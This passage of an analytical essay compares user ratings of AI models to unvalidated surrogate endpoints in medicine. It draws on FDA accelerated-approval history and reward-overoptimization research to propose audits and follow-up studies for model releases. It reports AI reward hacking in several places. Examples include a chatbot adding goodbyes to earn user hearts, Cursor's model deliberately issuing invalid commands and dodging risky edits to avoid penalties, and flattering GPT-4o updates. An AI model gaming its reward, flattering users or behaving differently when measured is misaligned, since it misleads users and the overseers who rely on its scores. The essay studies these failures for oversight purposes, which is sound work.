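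The upper limit is a surrogate threshold effect. A change that gains exactly 2.94 points on the eval is predicted to raise the outcome by 0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 0.22, so there is a 10 percent chance that the true effect is zero or negative.

An R-squared of 0.6 is higher than that of most cancer surrogates in Prasad's review, but the team would still have to test 80 percent of its changes. With an R-squared of 0.3, the shipping threshold would rise to 4.84 points and the team would have to test 97 percent.

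These figures assume that the team knows the true relationship and that effects follow a normal distribution. In practice, the team must estimate the relationship from past changes. In simulations of the rule with a target error rate of 5 percent, its error rate exceeded the target 20 percent of the time with 100 past changes and 6 percent of the time with 400.

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that tested thousands of headlines on its readers. An AI judge scored how clearly each headline described what readers would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. Across 183 headline changes, the corrected R-squared was 0.023. A headline would have had to gain 134 points on a 100-point scale to qualify for release without a test, so none qualified. Both measurements were fairly precise, so the R-squared was low mainly because clarity had little to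 do with clicks, not because of noise.

### Ratings as the surrogate and audited behaviour as the outcome

In Schultzberg's method, the endpoint is what users do or report. To judge whether ratings are evidence of alignment, we must instead treat the rating as the surrogate and audited behaviour as the outcome. Schultzberg does not propose this change, which is our own.

Each model update would be one point on a graph, with the change in ratings in an A/B test on the horizontal axis and the change in how often the model misbehaved on the vertical axis. Auditors would identify misbehavior by examining the model's actions without seeing the ratings.

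Auditors would have to review many sessions. Suppose they find misconduct in about 1 percent of sessions, and the effects of updates on this rate have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. To measure each effect with a chance error of the same size, as in Schultzberg's example, they would need about 2,200 sessions from each of the two versions compared, or 880,000 sessions for 200 updates. They would need far more for misconduct as rare as the break-ins that Anthropic found.

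The developer would also need enough updates. OpenAI updated one ChatGPT model twice in March 2026, and at that pace 200 updates would take more than eight years. Cursor's system could produce 200 in about six weeks, but they would all come from the same training method.

The closest published example comes from the bank Nubank. In *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale*, Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues (2026) compared successive versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries with their first version. They plotted each version's change in customer satisfaction against its change in how often it failed automated checks, such as whether it had fully resolved the problem. Bank staff had labelled the examples used to develop the checks. The two best versions failed 20 to 25 percentage points less often than the first version and raised satisfaction by about 37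 points. Another version barely improved on either measure.

This suggests that satisfaction can be a good guide to competent service, but the evidence is limited. Later versions built on earlier ones, so the points on the graph are not separate trials. Nubank had also used the checks to reject unpromising versions. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that a team can raise an agent's satisfaction score by passing difficult cases to human staff. Customers would probably notice most of the failures the checks covered, so the result provides little evidence about harms that customers can't see.

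### Whether people prefer safer models

More data exist on whether the models people prefer are also safer. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests that public leaderboards based on user votes can give early warning of models that invent facts. But *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) argues that votes reward models for seeming helpful and do little to ensure that they are correct, honest and safe.

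The medical data support the less favourable view. The model that clinicians preferred most failed on harmlessness in 18.0 percent of ratings, compared with 7.2 percent for the model in second place. For the 12 models with published figures, the correlation between preference and failure rate works out at −0.06, or practically zero. (A chart by Elhassan and colleagues gives −0.61, which those figures do not reproduce.)

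However, the models answered different questions, and five of them had to interpret images of heart recordings, which they usually got wrong. Without those five, the correlation is +0.22, but with only seven models left, that is also compatible with no relationship.

*PersistBench* (2026), a test of how models use long-term memories about users, provides contrary evidence. Six annotators gave 150 ratings of eight models, and the models they preferred were much less sycophantic, with a correlation of −0.88 between preference and sycophancy failures. The annotators were validating the benchmark, so they may have been more alert than ordinary users to the failures it measures.

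The results also depend on what people are asked to judge. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) found that most human evaluations improved as models scored higher on standard capability tests, but evaluations of safety, and of dishonesty and harm under adversarial prompts, tended to get worse. A single approval score could hide this difference. The decline may be because more capable models are easier to push into bad behaviour, or because the safety evaluations are poor.

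Even a strong correlation between user ratings and safety across models would be cross-system evidence, which may not predict whether an update that raises one model's ratings also makes it safer. Two models from different companies differ in many ways, and whatever makes one both safer and more popular may have nothing to do with what the update changes.

### When raters' errors differ between versions

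Ratings can also mislead if people judge one version less accurately than the other. Schultzberg's formula for errors by automated judges applies equally to human raters.

Suppose that raters approve 90 percent of good answers and reject 95 percent of bad ones. If they do so for both versions, their errors only shrink the measured effect. A real gain of 2.0 percentage points in the share of good answers appears as a gain of 1.7. If their accuracy changes with the version, and 65 percent of the new version's answers are good, the formula becomes

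apparent change = 0.85 × real change + 0.65 × change in approval of good answers + 0.35 × change in approval of bad answers.

The 0.85 is 0.90 + 0.95 − 1. Small changes in the raters' accuracy can reverse the result:

| | A gain that looks like a loss | A loss that looks like a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are good | 63% → 65% | 67% → 65% |
| Good answers that raters approve | 90% → 87% | 90% → 90% |
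| Bad answers that raters approve | 5% → 5% | 5% → 11% |
| Approval rate | 58.55% → 58.30% | 61.95% → 62.35% |
| Real change | +2.0 points | −2.0 points |
| Apparent change | −0.25 points | +0.40 points |

In the first case, Schultzberg's, raters are slightly less likely to approve good answers from the new version, perhaps because its style is unfamiliar. In the second, they are slightly worse at spotting its faults. The loss would also look like a 0.25-point gain if raters spotted faults equally well but approved good answers 3 points more often.

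The 6-point increase in approval of bad answers is small compared with the 18-point increase in approval of wrong programs that Wen and colleagues measured in their programming task. Under the formula, an 18-point increase could hide a fall of up to 7.5 points in the share of good answers.

Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because it makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias. The developer needs experts to check a random sample of answers from both versions and estimate the raters' accuracy on each. If the developer knows only that the raters' accuracy might differ by up to 3 points between versions, an apparent loss of 0.25 points could be anything from a real loss of 3.8 points to a real gain of 3.2.

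### Bridging between kinds of update

Torcetrapib showed the danger of judging a new class of drug by a relationship learned from older ones. AI developers face the same problem because the changes they make vary widely, from rewording instructions to adding tools, training on new data or replacing the underlying model. When Nubank replaced GPT-4.1 with GPT-5, for example, its agent answered without looking up customer data until the developers explicitly instructed it to look the data up first.

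Combining different kinds of change can create a relationship between the surrogate and the outcome that doesn't exist within any one kind. Suppose one kind tends to lower both measures and another tends to raise both, but the two measures are unrelated within each kind. On a graph, the changes form one cloud at the lower left and another at the upper right, and a line through both looks convincing. In Schultzberg's example, R-squared is zero within each cloud and 0.81 for the two combined.

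In a simulation of this problem, Schultzberg assigned an R-squared of 0.72 to changes meant to resemble small prompt edits and 0.02 to changes meant to resemble model replacements. The two classes combined had an R-squared of 0.27. A rule based on the combined data shipped about 10 percent of the model replacements, and 10.6 percent of those shipped were not improvements, compared with an intended limit of 5 percent. A rule based on model replacements alone would have sent all of them for testing.

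Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* describes the same difficulty in using AI to predict how people will respond to a change. On the Upworthy headlines, the AI's raw predictions recovered only 39 percent of the effect measured in readers. After the researchers used flexible statistical models to calibrate the predictions against past experiments, chance could explain the remaining difference between the estimate and the measured effect. They warn that nobody can verify such a calibration for an untried kind of change, and that it becomes less trustworthy the more the new change differs from past ones. It may also stop working when the provider updates the AI.

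Suppose a developer's better-rated updates have usually been more accurate too, because most of them corrected mistakes. Once the developer trains the model to get high ratings, an update can raise them by any means that works on users, including flattery. The past link between ratings and accuracy therefore doesn't show that such an update is more accurate.

A change of tone may also break the relationship between ratings and accuracy. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that this training also makes models more sycophantic. If users like the warmer tone, ratings will rise while accuracy falls, even if they rose together in earlier updates.

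### How releasing on the measure cuts off outcome data

A surrogate can also stop predicting an outcome without anyone noticing. If a team ships the changes with the best eval results and runs A/B tests only on the doubtful ones, it never learns how the untested changes affected users. Schultzberg proves that the remaining data are compatible with any failure rate among those changes, from zero to 100 percent.

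Schultzberg simulated a case in which large gains on the eval stop helping users, as could happen if developers learned to improve the score without improving the product. The share of shipped changes that failed to help users rose from about 6 percent to 31 percent, above the rule's limit of 10 percent. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7 percent of simulations. Also testing a random 40 percent of the changes that would otherwise have shipped untested raised the detection rate to 96 percent.

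A company's existing records may be incomplete in this way if it collected outcomes only for changes that had passed an earlier check. The noise correction can then subtract more variation than the data contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R-squared of 0.6 is then estimated as 1. The company can correct for this if it knows exactly what the check was.

Developers would lose data on ratings in the same way if they audited a model's behaviour mainly when ratings were poor or users complained. Updates with excellent ratings would receive the least scrutiny, including any that earned those ratings by hiding their faults. Developers could avoid this by auditing a random sample of the best-rated updates as thoroughly as the doubtful ones. A developer with only a few major releases a year would need to audit most or all of them, because a small sample would reveal very little.

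## Objections to comparing AI systems with drugs

Medicine's experience suggests the following argument about releasing AI models:

1. Nobody has validated user ratings as a surrogate for alignment.
2. Surrogates that nobody had validated have sometimes hidden serious harm.
3. Model updates resemble drugs in the respects that allowed this harm.
4. Good ratings alone therefore don't justify releasing an update.

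The first premise is hard to dispute, since no developer has published a comparison of ratings with audited behaviour across many updates. The conclusion is modest, because ratings might still justify a release together with other evidence. Critics are more likely to object that the failed surrogates in medicine are unrepresentative, or that AI differs from drugs in ways that make ratings safer to rely on.

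### Whether the famous failures are typical

People remember CAST and torcetrapib because they went badly wrong. Other surrogates have served medicine well. *Scoping and targeted reviews to support development of SPIRIT and CONSORT extensions* lists blood pressure for stroke, LDL cholesterol for heart attacks and viral load for AIDS as standard examples of markers considered likely to predict outcomes. Refusing to use surrogates can also discourage research by delaying new treatments. The Institute for Progress' *Proxy Praxis* (2025) cites an estimate that each year cut from the time needed to bring a cancer treatment to market raises research investment by 7 to 23 percent.

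The known successes may be unrepresentative too, because researchers can discover a failure only if they measure the true endpoint. The Institute for Progress cites a 2024 review of 37 surrogates used in trials for chronic diseases other than cancer. For 22, the reviewers found no published meta-analysis linking treatment effects on the surrogate to effects on patients. Only three of the other 15 showed consistently strong associations. Cancer surrogates fail trial-level tests more often than they pass. *Progression-free survival as a surrogate for overall survival in oncology trials* found that even among the 47 studies that declared this surrogate valid, 15 gave no quantitative support.

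Even with a reliable count of successes, we would not know whether to trust a surrogate for a new treatment. In December 2025 the FDA accepted bone density as a surrogate endpoint for osteoporosis trials, after a project that began in 2013. Yet *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* lists bone density among the surrogates that have misled doctors, because fluoride increased both bone density and fractures. Bone density can predict fractures well for most osteoporosis drugs and still fail to do so for fluoride.

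Failed surrogates in medicine show that a plausible surrogate can hide serious harm even when it predicts outcomes well in individual patients, and that experts may not be able to tell in advance. The critics are right that this doesn't make it probable that user ratings of AI hide serious harm. But the possibility is enough reason to ask for more evidence than ratings. How much more depends on how much harm a mistaken release would do.

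### Withdrawing an update

One objection is that OpenAI withdrew its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, whereas the deaths in CAST were irreversible. But this compares withdrawing a treatment with undoing a harm. Doctors could also stop prescribing flecainide within days, but it took about three years from when the drug reached the market to find out that they should.

AI developers can move every user back to the old version at once, without having to reach thousands of doctors, and they can start by giving an update to a small share of users. Most harms from a chatbot are also much less serious than death. Developers can therefore reasonably release a typical update on weaker evidence than a new heart drug would need.

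This advantage is greatest when harm shows up quickly. The flattery was obvious enough that users complained about it over a weekend. A subtler harm could continue for months, and even a rare one could affect many people. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at more than 800 million people a week, so a harm that affected one user in 100,000 each week would reach about 8,000 people in the first week. Those users would not get back lost money or relationships when the developer restored the old model. If the developer had published the model for anyone to download, it could not withdraw it at all.

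### Other evaluations

Developers can also reply that they never rely on ratings alone. Before an A/B test, OpenAI runs automated tests and safety evaluations, and its experts spend time using the model. This is a fair objection to anyone who says developers release models based on popularity. The argument's conclusion is only about ratings used alone, so the objection doesn't contradict it but does limit how many releases it applies to.

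Additional evaluations help most if they catch the harms that ratings miss. Suppose ratings miss one in five harmful updates, and a set of automated tests also misses one in five. If the failures are unrelated, only one harmful update in 25 gets past both. If both miss the same updates, one in five still gets through, and the developer may be more confident because two measures agree.

In April 2025 the other evaluations missed much the same problems as the ratings. OpenAI writes that the safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. It used its tests for problems such as deception and invented facts mainly to track progress. OpenAI also overrode its expert testers, which shows that a company can collect several kinds of evidence and still base its decision on ratings.

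### Users are closer to the outcome

Most patients care about the electrical signals on an electrocardiogram only because of what they might predict. Users of AI systems, by contrast, know what they asked for and can often tell whether they got it. Their ratings therefore indicate satisfaction more reliably than extra heartbeats predicted survival. When users can check the result, their ratings are often good evidence of benefit too.

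Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a model can cheat a simulated test without anyone objecting, but that people trying to get work done are less forgiving. They trained Cursor's programming assistant on user interactions, which made its edits 2.28 percent more likely to remain in the user's code and reduced dissatisfied replies by 3.13 percent. Whether an edit survives is probably better evidence of benefit than a thumbs-up. Jackson and colleagues add that improving the reward must improve the model if the reward captures what users want, but validation is still needed to establish that it does.

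User ratings are less reliable than heart recordings in one respect. The recordings in CAST correctly showed that the extra beats had gone, but a user can misjudge the answer they are rating, because the model that wrote it can also make it more persuasive. Seeing how an answer affects their own life also doesn't help a user judge whether it harms a stranger, and avoiding such harm is part of alignment.

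### Selecting by a measure and training on it

The most important difference between drugs and AI is that developers train many AI models on user ratings, which makes the ratings less trustworthy. Chemists fix a drug's molecule before the trial, and investigators use the surrogate to decide whether it works. Drug development also involves some selection by surrogates, because companies screen many compounds, but flecainide did not change in response to patients' heart recordings.

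Selection means choosing among candidates that already exist. In best-of-n sampling, for example, a model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that a reward model scores highest. Reinforcement learning goes further because each round of training changes the model that writes the next round's answers. After thousands of rounds, the model may routinely write answers that the original would almost never have produced.

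Even plain selection can backfire if it is strong enough. Suppose a model writes three kinds of answer:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Rating | Real value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre | 79% | 5 | 5 |
| Good | 20% | 7 | 8 |
| Flattering but harmful | 1% | 9 | 2 |

Ratings look like a good surrogate here, with a correlation of 0.76 between rating and value. A researcher who checked 50 random answers would have a 61 percent chance of seeing no flattering ones, and would then find that higher-rated answers were always better. Now suppose the developer generates several answers and always keeps the one with the highest rating:

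| Number of candidates | Average rating of the winner | Average value of the winner | Chance that the winner is flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 1% |
| 10 | 7.0 | 7.1 | 10% |
| 100 | 8.3 | 4.2 | 63% |
| 500 | 9.0 | 2.0 | 99% |

Choosing the highest-rated of ten candidate answers helps, because the winner is usually a good answer. With 100 candidates, at least one is likely to be flattering, and a flattering answer always gets the highest rating. The result is worse than choosing at random, even though the ratings are higher than ever. Reinforcement learning can have the same effect without generating 100 candidates for each question, because it can make a model that rarely flattered users do so routinely.

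### Goodhart's law and its causal variant

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". People now usually state Goodhart's law more simply: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen:

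- **Regressional:** the highest scores partly reflect luck or error, so the winner is worse than its score suggests.
- **Extremal:** the measure works in the ordinary range but not at the extremes, as in the example with 100 candidates.
- **Causal:** someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't raise the goal, although the two usually go together.
- **Adversarial:** someone with a different goal exploits the measure.

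The causal variant corresponds to a marker off the causal path, like the CD4 counts that interleukin-2 raised without making patients healthier. Training an AI system can likewise raise a measure without improving what it stands for, even if no one intends this.

In Meta's experiment with heart reactions, for example, a goodbye had been a sign of a good conversation, but the model could say it without having one. Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Training on predicted hearts raised the share of messages containing "bye" from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent in the milder version and 2.8 percent in the stronger one. Both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the stronger one sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had typed gibberish.

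Extra goodbyes probably explain little of the 28 percent rise in hearts, because at their usual advantage they would have added only about 2 percent. Han and colleagues think the main change was a more cheerful tone, which users may really have liked. But helpfulness, as scored by a reward model trained on expert judgments, fell by 4 percent in the milder version and 16 percent in the stronger one.

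This experiment also shows why earlier validation may not carry over. Predicted hearts had closely tracked actual hearts in earlier versions of the chatbot, but Meta had not trained any of those versions directly on hearts. For the trained versions, the predictions were still correct about the direction of change, but they could not show that these versions had learned a new way to earn hearts.

### The overoptimization curve

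Random error in ratings is not enough to make training backfire. Suppose a score equals an answer's true value plus unrelated noise, and both follow a normal distribution. Then

expected true value = average + (score − average) × V / (V + N),

where V is the variance of the true values, N is the variance of the noise, and the noise averages zero. If V and N are equal, an answer that scores 10 points above average is, on average, 5 points better. A higher score always means a higher expected value, so choosing the highest score disappoints but doesn't do harm.

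Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that optimizing a surrogate too far can have a worse effect, lowering the measure it stands in for. Collecting human judgments at every stage would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold scores. They trained smaller reward models on pairs of answers labeled by the large one, then optimized a language model against the smaller models' scores. The gold score first rose and then fell, while the score being optimized kept rising. They attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, because the simple noise described above can't produce one.

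They measured how far optimization had moved the model with the Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL), which is zero if the model's answers have the same probabilities as before and grows as they diverge. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.4 for the best of 10 answers and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of KL, the gain in the gold score followed these curves:

best-of-n: gain = d × (α − β × d)

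reinforcement learning: gain = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how much optimization helps at first, and β reflects how quickly the benefit wears off. Their values differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gain peaks when d = α / (2β) and disappears at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gain would peak at 1.25 when d reached 2.5, and at d = 5 the model would be no better than at the start. Gao and colleagues worked out the best-of-n formula from samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

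Recent experiments show that the problem persists in newer models and with other kinds of reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer medical questions, using an AI judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 training steps, a stronger judge also graded the model on separate questions. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31 percent. By step 600, the stronger judge's score had fallen, while the training judge's score had climbed to 72 percent. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5 percent to about 46 percent. Hiding a random 30 to 50 percent of the criteria at each step reduced this drop, but the score still ended near 53 percent.

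The stronger judge is only a surrogate for quality, but the same thing can happen when researchers know the right answers. *Better Call Reward (2026)* tested a legal model on 320 questions before and after training. The model's accuracy fell by 43 percentage points while its training reward rose. It got 141 questions wrong that it had got right before training, and improved on only four. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

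Collecting more ratings increases the gain that training can achieve, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a much larger model as the stand-in for people and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If the relationship were exactly proportional, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the gain by only about 40 percent. The pattern held even when noise reversed a third of the comparisons. The paper recommends limiting how far training moves a model according to how much preference data supports it.

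Optimizing a score more strongly doesn't always make the true outcome worse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for best-of-n and similar methods, stronger optimization can also improve the true outcome steadily, harm it from the start, or harm it first and help later. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a score that is always too high by the same amount. Such a score still ranks answers correctly, so optimizing it does no damage. The harm depends on whether the score's errors favour behaviour that the model can learn to produce more often. Anthropic's preference model, for example, did not select more disempowering replies as it chose from larger sets.

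Developers can also collect fresh ratings as the model changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models (2026)* reports that this slows overoptimization, but that the gains shrink with each round. Cursor frequently retrained its model on user reactions, and the model still found loopholes. Jackson and colleagues discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so it learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail a task. Later it avoided risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. The developers fixed both problems, which supports their view that close monitoring can turn cheating into useful information, but they first had to recognize the behaviour as cheating.

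Greater capability may make a flawed target more dangerous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives mathematical conditions under which pursuing almost any fixed goal about outcomes leads a sufficiently capable system to catastrophe, while a suitably limited system produces good results. Real systems may or may not meet those conditions. Unlike a drug, a capable system might also behave differently when someone is measuring it.

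### A treatment that keeps changing

A long trial of alignment would be difficult because alignment has no countable event like death and because models change often. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, or one every ten weeks on average, so a study with CAST's average follow-up of ten months would have spanned about four of them. By contrast, flecainide is the same molecule it was in 1989, so doctors can still use what CAST found.

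Updates often change only part of a model's behaviour, so findings about one version may still be informative about the next. Assuming that they are is a form of bridging, and this assumption is riskiest when the developer has changed how it trains the model.

AI companies also rarely keep comparison groups for long. Meta's tests of its chat characters lasted a week each, and once a company gives everyone an update, no randomly chosen group remains on the old version. If users become more dependent on the model or worse at judging its answers over the next year, the company can compare them only with their earlier selves, and much else in their lives will have changed too. CAST, by contrast, had a placebo group for as long as patients took the two drugs.

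## Acting on a measure before it has been validated

Developers will release many more updates before anyone can validate user ratings against alignment, so those who rely on ratings will be acting on an unvalidated surrogate. For serious diseases, the United States also lets a company sell a drug based on its effect on an unvalidated surrogate, as long as the company then tests whether patients benefit.

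### Two grades of surrogate

US law distinguishes two grades of surrogate, which the FDA's *Table of Surrogate Endpoints That Were the Basis of Drug Approval* sets out. A surrogate "known to predict clinical benefit", such as blood pressure, can support traditional approval. Accelerated approval, which comes with conditions, can be based on a surrogate that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit, such as the removal of amyloid plaques, protein deposits in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease.

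"Reasonably likely" has no numerical threshold. In its original rules, the FDA wrote that the evidence could come from epidemiology, the biology of the disease or the effects of treatment, and that the decision was "inevitably a matter of judgment". The agency judges each use of a surrogate separately.

Under accelerated approval, the FDA lets a company sell a drug once the company has shown that the drug improves the surrogate. The company must then run a confirmatory trial. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a traditional one. Otherwise, it can withdraw the approval.

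### The record of accelerated approval

The FDA created the accelerated approval pathway in 1992 because people were dying of AIDS while promising drugs went through long trials. According to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), it gave patients early access to HIV drugs and later to several important cancer drugs. The paper cites an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had given 911,000 patients a total of 263,000 extra years of life by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

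The FDA granted 344 accelerated approvals between June 1992 and December 2024, counting each use of a drug separately. Friends of Cancer Research's *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval* reports that 189 (55 percent) had been converted to traditional approvals, 45 (13 percent) had been withdrawn, and 110 (32 percent) had been neither converted nor withdrawn. Most of those 110 were less than five years old.

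Conversion to regular approval doesn't always mean that a trial has shown a benefit to patients. *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs*, from the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR), describes a study of 46 accelerated approvals from 2013 to 2017. The FDA had converted 63 percent of them, but only 43 percent had demonstrated a clinical benefit. Of all the conversions in the study, including later ones, 40 percent rested on overall survival and 44 percent on progression-free survival, which is itself a surrogate.

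Confirmatory trials also run late. In 2022 a government inspector found that 104 drugs had unfinished trials, and that 35 of those drugs had trials past their original completion dates. One reason is that patients are less willing to join a trial once they can get the drug from their doctor.

Congress tightened the rules for accelerated approval in December 2022, after a dispute over the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The FDA's advisers had voted against traditional approval, but the agency granted accelerated approval because the drug removed amyloid. The FDA can now require a confirmatory trial to be underway before it approves a drug, and it can withdraw approvals faster. Companies must report progress every six months instead of once a year. According to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, the agency can also set enrolment targets, a completion date and an agreed protocol. In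 January 2025, the FDA proposed criteria for when a trial counts as underway. *Accelerated approval* (Al-Faruque, 2025) linked the proposal to complaints that companies finished trials late or not at all.

Decisions have become faster. Jenei, Hahn and colleagues (2025) found in *Trends in time to withdrawal and full approval* that the median time to conversion to full approval for cancer drugs had fallen from 4.3 to 2.3 years. Part of that fall may be an artefact, because recently approved drugs can be counted only if they converted quickly. The FDA has also become more willing to act on failed trials. Kaltenboeck and colleagues count six withdrawals of cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021, and 25 since.

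The FDA still applies the standard unevenly. In 2016 it approved eteplirsen for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a muscle-wasting disease in which patients lack the protein dystrophin. Key FDA staff thought raising dystrophin to at least 10 percent of normal would be reasonably likely to help, but the drug had raised it to less than 1 percent. The manufacturer has missed the deadline for confirming a benefit but still sells the drug. In November 2026, by contrast, the FDA rejected ivonescimab, a lung cancer drug that had not at first extended survival (Gardner, 2026, *Summit shares fall as FDA rejects closely watched PD-1/VEGF drug*).

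### Bevacizumab in breast cancer

Bevacizumab, sold as Avastin, slows the growth of the blood vessels that feed a tumour. In February 2008 the FDA granted it accelerated approval for breast cancer that had spread, based on a single trial, E2100 (*Regulatory withdrawal of medicines marketed with uncertain benefits* gives the history). In that trial, adding bevacizumab to chemotherapy doubled median progression-free survival, but patients did not live longer.

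Later trials found much smaller gains, which *Antiangiogenic therapy in breast cancer* sets out:

| Trial | Chemotherapy in both groups | Gain in median progression-free survival |
|---|---|---|
| E2100 | Paclitaxel | 5.9 months |
| AVADO | Docetaxel | 1.9 months |
| RIBBON-1 | Capecitabine | 2.9 months |
| RIBBON-1 | An anthracycline or a taxane | 1.2 months |
| MERiDiAN | Paclitaxel | 2.2 months |

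None of the first three trials found a survival benefit. The FDA concluded that AVADO and RIBBON-1 had failed to confirm the size of the original effect, and in July 2010 its advisers voted 12 to 1 against keeping the approval. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers about Avastin*, the drug also caused more serious side effects, and its risks outweighed its benefits. The manufacturer, Genentech, appealed, but the FDA's commissioner ruled against it in late 2011, writing that the new trials "have not verified the clinical benefit shown in E2100" (FDA Law Blog, *FDA Withdraws Avastin Breast Cancer Indication Approval*).

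Neither AVADO nor E2100 found that bevacizumab improved survival. A benefit might have been hard to see in AVADO, because 40 percent of its patients received the drug later in their treatment (*Bevacizumab and Breast Cancer*), but E2100 did not allow patients to switch to it.

Many of the people whom Kaltenboeck and colleagues interviewed think the pathway worked as intended in this case, but the withdrawal still took almost four years. One trial can also overstate the effect on the surrogate itself. MERiDiAN, published after the withdrawal, tested the same combination as E2100 and found less than half the gain, mainly because patients on chemotherapy alone did better than those in E2100. A single impressive A/B test could mislead an AI developer in the same way.

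### The evidence behind the official list

Traditional approval is supposed to rest on stronger evidence, since the company doesn't have to run a confirmatory trial afterwards. But the 2024 review, which found no published meta-analysis for 22 of 37 chronic-disease surrogates, included many surrogates that the FDA accepts for traditional approval. The meta-analyses that did exist often showed weak relationships. Craven (2024), in *Study*, reports that they covered 109 pairings of a surrogate with a clinical outcome. For 59 of these, researchers had calculated how much of the variation in the outcome the surrogate explained, and only 10 met the reviewers' standard for strong evidence.

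A surrogate may be valid even without a meta-analysis. The FDA says it also considers biological mechanisms and its own analyses of patient data, but the public can't check evidence that the agency doesn't publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Confirming Hope* therefore proposes that the FDA publish a summary of the evidence for each surrogate on its list and name the outcome the surrogate is supposed to predict. Independent advisers would review the list every year, and the FDA would drop surrogates that failed. Public agencies would pay for the validation studies, because a company that already sells a drug has little to gain from discrediting the surrogate used to approve it.

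The Institute for Progress says the FDA is strictest with new surrogate endpoints and rarely re-examines old ones. User ratings could escape scrutiny in the same way, since developers already collect them and are used to relying on them.

### Conditions for releasing a model on its ratings

Accelerated approval suggests five conditions that a developer could attach to an update released mainly because users liked it.

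The developer would first name the true endpoint the ratings are supposed to predict. In Schultzberg's example of a customer support agent, the endpoint is that the agent solves the problem without passing it to a human and the customer doesn't return within seven days. Nubank's automated checks of its own agent served a similar purpose. Naming an endpoint takes little work for a narrow product, but a general chatbot would need several, and alignment would need expensive audits. Naming endpoints first prevents a developer from picking a flattering outcome after seeing the results. It would also expose missing measurements, such as OpenAI's lack of a sycophancy test in April 2025.

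A follow-up study would then measure that outcome, with its size, method and end date fixed before the release. It could catch bad advice that pleased people when they received it. The main changes OpenAI promised after April 2025 concern pre-launch checks, which are useful but can't detect harms that take months to appear. Suppose 5 percent of users on the old version would report, three months later, that the AI's advice had cost them money. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise to 6 percent, the developer would need about 11,000 replies from each group. If one person in five replied, it would have to contact about 55,000 people per group. A chatbot with hundreds of millions of users has enough people to contact, so the main drawbacks would be the time the study takes and the risk of an unwelcome result.

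The follow-up is much more informative if a randomly chosen group of users stays on the old version until the follow-up ends. Comparing the groups could reveal gradual harms, such as growing dependence on the AI. Technology companies have used long-term comparison groups for other products, but Meta's week-long tests of its chat characters were too short for this purpose. This is easier for a developer than for a drug company because the developer doesn't need to recruit anyone and can delay the update for some users. However, it would have to keep two models running, and the comparison group would miss any improvements. Some people in that group might also use a rival's newer chatbot, which would obscure differences between the groups, as later use of bevacizumab may have done in AVADO.

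The developer would also audit a random share of the updates that looked safe, because otherwise it would stop learning how those updates turn out. In Schultzberg's simulation of test scores that stop predicting the outcome, audits typically revealed the problem within three or four rounds of releases and cut failed releases from 59 to 23. The audits run alongside the release, so they don't delay it, but some users must stay on the old version. Anthropic's search for break-ins shows that a developer can check records on a large scale, although it covered security tests, not a random sample of popular releases.

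Finally, the developer would decide in advance what result would make it withdraw the update, so that withdrawal doesn't depend on a public outcry, as it did with OpenAI's flattering model. Schultzberg's proposed trigger limits the chance of a false alarm to about 5 percent over the life of the system. When it goes off, the team stops releasing that kind of change on test scores alone. Similarly, the FDA's policy is to remove a surrogate from its list if confirmatory trials fail to show the expected benefit. When a well-rated update turns out to be harmful, developers should withdraw it and also reconsider their trust in ratings.

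Withdrawing something popular is difficult even when there is evidence of harm. After several patients died of liver failure, the FDA demanded a halt to shipments of Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. Parents protested, and the agency let treatment resume for patients who could still walk. An AI developer would face similar pressure from satisfied users and would also risk losing revenue. A written rule wouldn't remove that pressure, but would make giving in more obvious.

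### The cost of waiting

Delay can also do harm. If an update gives more accurate medical answers, people keep getting less accurate ones while testing continues. Developers also lose money and customers while they wait. Drug companies routinely pay more than $100 million for a voucher that shortens FDA review by four to six months, according to the Institute for Progress.

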